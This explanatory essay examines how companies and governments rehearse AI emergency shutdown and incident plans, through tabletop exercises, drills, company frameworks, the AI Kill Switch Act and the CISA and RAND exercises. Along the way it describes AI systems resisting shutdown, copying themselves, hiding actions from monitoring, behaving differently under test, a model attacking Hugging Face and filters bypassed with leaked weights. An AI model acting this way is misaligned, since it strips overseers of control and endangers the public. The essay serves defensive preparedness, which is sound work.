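# Rehearsing AI Emergency Shutdown and Incident Plans Without Full-Scale Tests

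## What an AI emergency plan contains and how such plans are tested

An AI emergency plan sets out in writing who detects, decides, acts, informs others and restores service when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. Some AI companies now have such plans, and governments have started on theirs. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts "artificial intelligence security" incidents on the same watch list as earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as AI agents spread through the economy.

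An untested plan can fail for mundane reasons. The engineer with the right password may be on a plane, or two executives may each believe that the other gives the order. But fully testing a plan for shutting down a widely used AI system means shutting down the system. The people who depend on it lose access, something may break during shutdown or restart, and a rival government may notice data centres shutting down and worry about what will happen next. Companies and governments therefore have to rely on smaller tests and lessons from real incidents, and it isn't obvious how much confidence either can justify.

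### The six steps of a plan

The hardest case for a plan is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' intent and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research institute RAND, found gaps in detection, escalation and containment, the three stages of response it examined. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, defines the term more narrowly, counting only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The broader definition is more useful for rehearsal because it includes small failures that a company can practise on.

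Gruetzemacher's stages run from detection and verification through response to recovery. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for companies, uses a four-part cycle from cybersecurity and covers notifying customers and regulators in more detail. Combined, these schemes have six steps: detect, assess, decide, act, notify and restore.

O'Brien and colleagues follow one invented case through all six. A company sells access to a powerful model. Another firm's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) leak, and people use the leaked model to write prompts that get past the first company's filters. The first company's model is soon giving out a process for developing airborne rabies.

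At a company, a monitoring team is responsible for detection. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a security operations centre, the round-the-clock team that large firms already have for cyberattacks. In the rabies case, the centre's software flags a jump in suspicious prompts at about the time users start boasting of their success on Twitter. Governments see much less than companies do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists methods the US government might use: regular interviews with researchers at the leading companies, auditors inside those companies, a hotline with trained staff, and tests by its AI safety institute, which at the time depended on companies volunteering access. A year later, Somani and colleagues found that detection still depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They added that a model may behave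 differently in tests than in use.

Next, someone has to work out whether the alarm is real and how serious the situation is. Company analysts sort alerts into real incidents, harmless known activity (such as a security test) and false alarms. Officials need a common severity scale, and several now exist. Chinese guidelines of September 2025 define four levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, has a top level of 5, at which control mechanisms have broken down and corrections no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, so an exercise that opens with a clear alarm skips the difficult task of recognizing the incident.

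During assessment, responders also have to determine whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial, a distinction Gruetzemacher makes. An accidental loss of control might involve many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, and disconnecting the agents from each other ends it. In the adversarial kind, a system works against its operators and adapts to whatever the responders do.

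In the third step, the person or body with shutdown authority, meaning the right to order a shutdown, decides whether to order one. In O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, an analyst escalates the incident to the head of the operations centre, who takes it to the chief information security officer and can call an emergency meeting. They would let software decide where a person would be too slow, and they suggest that companies consider giving shutdown authority to many people, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. It is less clear who holds this authority in government. RAND has run exercises that simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which recommends a response to an AI crisis. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent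 approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks.

In the rabies case, the company then removes all access to the model. It considers exempting its most trusted customers but decides against it because attackers could hijack their accounts. For a government facing runaway AI research inside a company, Wasil and colleagues sketch a response for the first 48 hours: halt further development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together.

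Notification has firmer rules than any other step, and Zhang and colleagues list the deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies also have to tell their customers and any other developer whose models may share the flaw. A report can meet its deadline and still leave out information officials need. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments in the exercises depended on what the developer chose to share. Governments also have to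 act after receiving a report, but The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, notes that no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

Restoring service may be the most dangerous part of the response. The company in the rabies case trains its defences against a copy of the leaked model, tests the fix, perhaps has outsiders certify the results, and only then turns the model back on. Regulators can require that outside review. Gruetzemacher explains that if responders lift containment before removing the threat, they recreate the conditions they started from, and that an adversarial system may have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. Afterwards, someone writes an after-action report on what responders learned from the incident or exercise and what should change.

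### What a shutdown does physically

"Shutdown" can mean anything from revoking one credential to disabling a model for every user. A running model is a program on chips in a data centre, working from a stored file of weights. In the smallest shutdown, an operator stops one run of the program but leaves the file in place, so someone can start the model again.

Revoking credentials cuts off an AI agent's access to other systems without stopping the program itself. An agent works by logging in to systems such as email or cloud accounts, and it can no longer reach them once its passwords and digital keys stop working. A company can also revoke the credentials of a user who is misusing a model.

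When a company withdraws a model from users, its servers stop answering requests for it, as happened in June 2026 when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended. Less drastic measures include capping prompts per hour, filtering outputs, and limiting access to approved customers. The company may also have to withdraw older models if nobody knows whether they share the fault. Withdrawing a model from the public does not by itself stop the company's staff from running it, which matters if the danger lies in what the model does inside the company.

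The largest of these measures is to isolate a data centre by cutting its network links or power. This makes everything in the building inaccessible, including work unrelated to the emergency. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward technically, as long as it runs only in data centres.

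These plans all assume that the responders control the machines. Copies can end up elsewhere if a developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them, or, in the scenarios that worry Barnett and colleagues, the system copies itself. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their scheme because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Wasil and colleagues likewise note that stolen weights "cannot be 'unreleased'". Barnett and colleagues think that finding every copy could be effectively impossible if copies have spread to home computers or a network of hijacked ones. The last resorts they suggest for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic-pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response also includes cutting power, which he notes could affect people on life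 support.

A company that passes a shutdown test has shown that it can stop its own copies, but no test inside the company shows whether anyone could stop the others.

### From tabletop to full-scale exercise

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the standard American vocabulary for exercises in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The doctrine comes from preparing for floods, fires and terrorist attacks, but it transfers to AI fairly well. Suppose the company in the rabies case wanted to test its plan beforehand.

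Testing could start with a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a scenario without touching any system. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* says that the scenario stays fixed in the simplest kind. In a more advanced one, the facilitator adds new information during the discussion, called injects, such as a call from a journalist or another filter failure. A tabletop can show that two people both think they hold shutdown authority, or that the plan omits the hospital customers, but not whether the command to withdraw the model works or how long it takes. It also doesn't put participants under much pressure, since HSEEP tells facilitators to remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment".

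In a functional exercise, staff use their real procedures and communication channels in real time, but the effects are simulated. For example, the night analyst actually phones the security chief, who then has to find the lawyer. Controllers keep the exercise to a prepared list of events, and evaluators compare what people do with what the plan requires. This tests the steps from alert to shutdown order, including how long they take when people are tired or out of reach, but it does not test the shutdown itself.

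In a partial drill, staff actually carry out one step of the plan, or all of its steps on a small part of the system. The company might revoke one agent's credentials, or withdraw the model from one per cent of its users. HSEEP describes a drill as a check on a single operation or function, which evaluators measure against a set standard, so a drill can produce a figure such as the number of minutes between an order and its effect. However, a partial drill can miss failures that occur only at full scale. An older model that can handle one per cent of users may collapse if all of them fall back on it in the same minute.

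(HSEEP lists drills before functional exercises, presumably because they are smaller. For AI shutdown it makes more sense to rank exercises by how much of the real thing takes place, and that puts the partial drill higher.)

The top level is the full-scale exercise, in which staff carry out the whole plan with real people, equipment and effects. FEMA's full-scale exercises move real ambulances and crews, but planners simulate the disaster with smoke machines and mannequins. An AI shutdown differs from a flood or fire because a company can't simulate its effects while carrying it out in full. If the company disables its model for every user, every user loses the model, even if the event is called an exercise.

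### Validation and discovery

FEMA uses the word "validate" for nearly every kind of exercise, including tabletops. This blurs the difference between validation in the strict sense, which is evidence that a plan would work in a real emergency, and discovery, which is finding out what the plan lacks. The distinction matters a great deal when full-scale tests are not an option.

A tabletop exercise is enough to reveal a gap in the plan if the players can't agree on who may withdraw the model. If they do agree and talk through the plan smoothly, they have shown that they know it, but not that the withdrawal command works or that the security chief will answer the phone at four in the morning. An exercise at any level of realism can reveal a flaw, but it can show that a step works only if people carry out that step under conditions similar to the real ones.

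People who call for AI exercises tend not to distinguish training responders from validating the plan. Wasil and colleagues want regular drills "to ensure that the response machinery works in a real crisis", which is validation. Somani and colleagues want developers to hold regular training exercises to ensure their escalation protocols are effective. NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), presents regular drills as a stress test of its emergency plans. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, sets the goal of "operationally validated" response playbooks, yet the exercises it proposes are mainly meant to expose gaps, clarify who decides and give responders practice. Those are good reasons to hold an exercise, but an exercise that achieves them still falls well short of showing that the playbook works.

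Plans for adversarial loss of control may be impossible to validate. In a drill the model doesn't resist being switched off, so even a perfect result is evidence only about emergencies without resistance. Validation is more promising for accidental failures. Gruetzemacher proposes handling these with circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. A company can trip a small circuit breaker often, with little disruption, and build up a record of how it performs.

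### Three reasons against full-scale tests

Harm to users is the most certain of the three. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to do more damage than narrower restrictions, because it breaks the applications that other firms have built on the model, and in some industries this could lead to deaths. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before much had come to depend on either. Shutting down a widely used model would disrupt more. In a second hypothetical case, the company limits a model for everyone except customers such as emergency services. A full-scale shutdown test would have to include those services, which could endanger people calling for help.

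A test can also cause an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 while operators were testing whether a turbine, spinning down after a power cut, could keep the cooling pumps running until the diesel generators took over. An AI shutdown can go wrong in more ordinary ways. If an agent loses access halfway through moving a bank's records, the transfer is left incomplete. Careful planners set an abort condition, a limit fixed in advance at which they stop the drill. But this only helps if stopping the drill restores the systems to their earlier state, and it may not be possible to reverse a large shutdown quickly.

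The third reason is that an exercise can look hostile to others. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, in an exercise named Able Archer 83, and parts of the Soviet military raised their readiness in response. AI exercises could cause similar alarm. Barnett and colleagues describe a proposal under which states would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. A government that fears sabotage has good reason to practise isolating its data centres, but a rival that sees it do so may reasonably wonder what it is preparing for. The usual remedy is to give other states, companies or the public prior notice of the exercise. However, an announcement wide enough to calm a rival will usually reach the staff as well, and a drill that staff expect cannot test how quickly they would notice an emergency.

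## What laws and company policies say about rehearsal

Companies that develop the most powerful AI models increasingly have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but practising those plans is still largely up to them. Little is public about which companies and governments have practised theirs, and most of the evidence about companies comes from their own statements.

### Promises in company frameworks

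Since 2024, twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. SaferAI quoted Anthropic's promise to run exercises for incident scenarios and gave the company's escalation procedures 50 per cent.

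That promise came from an older policy. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as "a comprehensive rewrite", and the company had issued four more versions by July. The 2025 quotation therefore doesn't show what Anthropic commits to now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. By contrast, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and explains that the goals in its safety roadmap "are not hard commitments".

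The safeguards Anthropic lists there are mostly meant to prevent and detect harm. They include filters on dangerous biology and chemistry requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and logs of the company's own AI development that AI systems will search for signs of trouble. The closest thing to a drill is red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. But a red-team test can end once the attacker gets through, which is when an emergency plan would start, so even weekly tests may not show whether anyone can withdraw the model on a weekend.

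Promises to run exercises are also hard to check unless they include deadlines. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, which counted as a lapse only because its policy set a three-month interval.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address what the company calls "specific regulatory obligations", has a section on critical safety incidents. The section's headings run from detection and triage through investigation and mitigation to external reporting. They cover much of an emergency plan, but there is no separate heading for restoring service or for rehearsal.

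OpenAI's arrangements have been changing quickly. After one of its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its monitoring and containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it had paused its largest planned training run of one type and was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI denies this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for disclosing serious incidents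 to the public. Even a tabletop exercise held in the spring could have been out of date by the autumn, because the people and procedures may have changed.

The SaferAI assessors found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for having an executive dedicated to risk.

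### State and European rules

California and the European Union have given company frameworks some legal force. According to the assessors' summary, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. In Europe, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The summary lists duties to write, publish and submit documents, but no duty to rehearse.

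A voluntary promise to hold drills could therefore become enforceable in California, although the assessors say the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise drills vaguely or not at all, because a company that promises quarterly drills and skips one risks a fine. GovAI points out that company frameworks also served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Those frameworks said little about rehearsal, so lawmakers had little to copy on the subject.

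The three regimes are more specific about reporting, and the shortest deadline is 24 hours, in California. One incident could fall under all three, and staff would then have to decide within a day which rules apply and what they know well enough to report. The deadlines give companies a reason to rehearse reporting, but not shutdown. A company can practise reporting with few resources in a functional exercise, with lawyers drafting mock reports while engineers are still investigating.

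### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, deals directly with shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train, with computing priced at US cloud rates. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill therefore excludes developers with powerful models but little revenue, and models that companies keep to themselves.

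The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop the model from running, cut off access for all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

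The bill doesn't require companies to test any of this. Within 180 days, the department would publish standards for shutting down a model. These could recommend drills, but they would be voluntary. The department could also investigate companies and subpoena documents. But the bill requires it to check a shutdown only after a real order, when it must verify that the company complied, so the first official evidence that a switch works could come from an emergency.

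Another clause weakens the incentive to test. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that finds a faulty switch in a drill and repairs it. But a company that never tests its switch may never discover a defect, in which case the 30 days never start.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". This could be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitoring,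 or a loss of control. The department therefore couldn't order a shutdown based on a warning or for practice. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. A company that defied an order could face penalties of $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its covered incidents. This helps rehearsal, since a company could test whether a model resists shutdown, and the test would not trigger a report or an order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that prompted the bill began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so it might not have counted as a covered incident.

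At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast had not seen new bill text by the end of November. The reporting deadlines that companies might rehearse today could therefore change.

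### What companies and governments have practised

The best-documented example of companies rehearsing for disaster has little to do with shutdown. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They expect it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planners assume that Democrats would then move fast to shut down AI. The preparations mainly involve educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow.

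These exercises start after the harm has happened, and the engineers who would carry out the shutdown don't need to take part. The exercises can show an executive how a senator might react, but not whether the monitoring team would have noticed the attack or how long it would have taken to withdraw the model.

Anthropic declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". These sound like tabletop exercises, which could well include a shutdown. The statement includes no dates, scenarios or findings, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI has learned from them. OpenAI may also run more demanding drills that it doesn't talk about.

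Evidence about governments is more systematic but hard to interpret. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, rated 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and India. Their team looked for public evidence that each country had held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024, and that it had joined a multinational one. The published ratings combine these answers with others, so they do not show which countries have held exercises.

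About 40 per cent of the countries had what the researchers call "relatively stable arrangements" for responding to AI incidents. But the scoring rules let a country qualify by handling a real incident instead of holding an exercise, so this figure doesn't show how many countries held exercises.

The rating for cross-border cooperation is more informative. Fewer than 30 per cent of countries (at most seven) had stable arrangements, a grade that requires having joined a multinational exercise. Other countries may also have joined one but received a lower grade because they had no AI information-sharing agreement or joint safety notices.

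Even these exercises may not have involved shutting anything down. An exercise with an AI scenario could be an ordinary cybersecurity drill in which the attackers use AI, and one of the suggested sources is a network of computer emergency teams in the Asia-Pacific region. The researchers also relied on public information, so they would have missed any secret exercises.

Qiao and colleagues judged that only about a fifth of the countries they assessed had stable arrangements for controlling AI systems in use. To qualify, a country needed a procedure for suspending, withdrawing or otherwise taking over an AI system, and its authorities had to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. Emergency planners may learn more from these countries than from those that have only held discussions.

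### Should drills be mandatory?

One argument for a legal duty to rehearse is that competition discourages voluntary drills. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses to add safeguards may fall behind less careful rivals. Drills create a smaller version of the same problem. A company that withdraws a model from one per cent of its users to see what breaks will annoy paying customers, while a competitor can avoid this by skipping the drill. Much of the benefit of a reliable shutdown also goes to people outside the company. A rule for all large developers would remove the competitive disadvantage.

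In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law guarantees that leading companies can shut down a system. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't guarantee it either, because it would require a switch but no tests, a gap that drills could fill.

The obvious objection to exercises is that they take skilled staff away from other work, and live drills also disrupt customers. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. This supports writing plans and talking through them more than running live drills. But a company with $500 million in revenue from one AI system can afford regular tabletop exercises and can keep its live drills small enough to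 limit the harm to users.

Critics can also object that mandatory drills would become a formality. A company could rehearse the same easy scenario every year and send in a form. If the regulator only counts exercises, a morning's discussion counts as much as a live drill. To prevent this, someone outside the company should approve the scenario and grade the performance, as US regulators do with emergency exercises at nuclear plants. Some of the results should also be public. Companies could publish how long a shutdown took and whether they had fixed the faults from the previous drill, without showing attackers how the switch works. The Kill Switch Act would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit under it from public-records laws, so outsiders might never learn how a drill went.

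A harder objection to answer is that a government with a well-practised way to switch off a company's model could abuse it to punish a company it dislikes. Under the bill, the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force and the department that issued it would decide the request. If the department did not respond within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but it might lose many customers before the court ruled.

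A duty to hold drills doesn't require a government power to order shutdowns. The company's own staff can operate the switch while an inspector watches, and Congress could require this even if it removed the emergency powers from the bill. Leaving switches untested is poor protection against abuse. In June 2026, export controls from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, even though no kill switch law was in force. A government determined to stop a model may find another legal route, and a company that has never practised will then have to work out how to shut the model down safely while its customers are losing access.

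## Tabletop exercises on AI incidents: CISA in 2024 and RAND in 2025

Tabletop exercises are the cheapest way to rehearse an AI emergency, because participants only have to talk. Two American organisations have published enough about theirs to show how useful they are. In 2024 CISA, the agency that would carry out shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, had officials and companies practise sharing information about a security incident involving AI. RAND's exercises in 2025 dealt with a much worse case, in which AI agents that nobody controls have killed people and are spreading.

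### CISA's exercises and the playbook

CISA held its first AI incident exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with private companies, organised the four-hour session, which more than 50 AI experts attended. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, several firms that specialise in protecting AI systems, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

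The scenario, which CISA has since published, is a cybersecurity incident that unfolds in several stages around a system that uses AI. An executive from the security firm Palo Alto Networks described it as the compromise of a critical AI system. Participants worked through what each organisation would tell the others and how they would coordinate. Of the six steps in an emergency plan, this mostly covers notification, with some assessment. The AI system was being attacked, which is a different problem from a model that is itself doing harm.

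Most reported AI incidents have also happened without an attack, at least in the past. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95 per cent involved no attacker. Those figures predate today's AI agents, so the share may have changed. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies and runs hour-long tabletops on AI failures. In one of them, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The scenario has no intruder, and finding the cause of such a fault can take weeks. Brennen therefore wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, setting out what to do with the system in the meantime, but an exercise about an intruder may never reach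 that plan.

In CISA's second exercise, later in 2024, participants tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. They included AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own operations. Testing a draft is a better use of a tabletop than an open discussion, because people who have to find an answer in a document soon discover that a phone number is missing or that two pages contradict each other.

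The playbook's stated purpose narrowed between its announcement and its publication. In June 2024, CISA called it the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" and said it would help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their response to incidents. When CISA published it in January 2025 as the "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook", its stated purpose was to guide companies in voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and to explain what CISA might do with that information. The new title may mean little, since a Cisco engineer quoted in the January announcement still used the old one.

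CISA said the exercises, which involved about 150 specialists, helped refine the playbook. Its announcements don't list the refinements, so outsiders can't tell whether participants found parts of the draft unworkable or approved it with a few corrections. It is also unclear whether the narrower purpose came from the exercises, from lawyers or from companies that didn't want to promise more. The playbook relies on companies volunteering information, a weakness that Shamir and colleagues later found in European exercises too.

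### The sponsor since 2024

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised that the playbook would be "regularly updated". Many of the people who might have done that work have since left. Lisa Einstein, who facilitated the first exercise, became the agency's first chief AI officer in August 2024 (Axios, *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*, 2024) and left the following year. By May 2026 CISA had not replaced her and had lost roughly a third of its workforce, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

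The JCDC suffered a more sudden loss in July 2025, when its contract with the technology firm ICF lapsed because the Department of Homeland Security hadn't renewed it in time. One person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the unit went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10. The JCDC had only a small federal staff, and the contractors wrote its memos, arranged its meetings and managed its relations with other agencies. A playbook for sharing information depends on this kind of work. An industry source told Axios in 2026 that companies now found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, which is close to the question CISA had designed the two exercises to answer.

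CISA's leaders deny that the agency is too weak to do its job. According to Cybersecurity Dive, acting director Nick Andersen insisted in June 2026 that CISA was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the White House's executive order on AI security. He had earlier told staff that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people. In November he set new priorities for the agency, including partnerships (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*).

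Others may take over part of its role, though it isn't clear who. The White House ordered a separate centre for sharing information on AI security in 2025, but in February 2026 the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By November the White House had an AI task force, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA was missing from public discussions of it. Experts warned that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with companies that run critical infrastructure. Companies that learned in 2024 whom to call would be wise to confirm that those contacts are still current.

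Federal advice has since addressed shutdown more directly. In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre urged AI companies to write "shut down policies" on when to take a model or a test offline. The voluntary guidance, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), also calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. Their involvement might improve decisions, but it could also delay urgent ones. A company could test for such delays with a tabletop exercise in which the executive is on a long flight.

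### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's exercises started at a point where a company's plan had already failed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in the spring of 2025. Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise that required no preparation from participants, who played the senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee. A facilitator played the national security advisor and chaired the meeting, an expert briefed the group on events, and a notetaker recorded the discussion.

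In the first turn, the committee meets after a massive cyberattack on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software). The attack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Similar attacks have occurred in other countries, according to an intelligence assessment. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss the likely culprit, decide what to recommend to the president, and consider how to prevent another attack.

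The second turn is set a week later. Officials have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started to act for themselves, for instance by taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. Participants review their earlier recommendations and decide what to do now.

According to the report's table, 50 people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven at the senior level that the exercise simulated, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely across the four groups. The fourth consisted of eleven current or former officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. RAND wanted a broad range of participants because nobody knows which kind of experience will matter in an AI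 crisis. But the choices a junior analyst makes while playing the secretary of defense are better evidence of what an intelligent person would think of than of what a secretary of defense would do.

### What the participants found

The groups could not settle on a response without deciding whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war that called for an assertive response to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, the United States would have to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close technical cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess early in the crisis could rule out the right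 response later.

Participants in every run therefore suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Some of these steps could still do harm. Isolating a data centre may be sensible whether the attacker is a state or a machine, but it could cut a hospital off from patient records stored there.

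All four groups questioned whether the United States could carry out a coordinated, wide-scale shutdown of cyber-physical systems. Participants wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines but didn't know which those were. The government would need to know which machines are in use and be able to reach the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. The shutdown command would also have to work after an attacker had got into the machines' software, so some participants suggested building in physical switches. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became common in networked products.

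Participants had the same trouble with infrastructure. When asked what to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list includes water, for example, but doesn't specify which pumping station to disconnect. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive preventive action, even if it was disruptive. That could be a bad combination in a real emergency, when frightened officials want to act quickly but have only crude ways of doing so.

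Only two of the four groups discussed how the public might react, and they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Only one group pointed out that a rogue agent of this kind would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Officials might then be unable to reach the companies and foreign governments their plans relied on, which is a serious flaw in almost any response plan.

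### How far to trust the findings

Attribution mattered to participants partly because RAND withheld the attacker's identity and then asked them who was responsible. The more useful finding is that their answers led to incompatible responses, because the scenario didn't require this.

Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs, to sharpen the discussion. This is good practice for collecting ideas, but it makes agreement among the groups less impressive than it would be after four identical runs, because the revisions may have steered later groups towards subjects that interested earlier ones.

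Four runs are also too few to find every flaw. If each group independently has a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that all four miss it is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. The telephone problem may have been such a flaw, and there could be others like it that nobody mentioned. More runs would help, especially with different kinds of people, so a two-hour format that needs no preparation is sensible.

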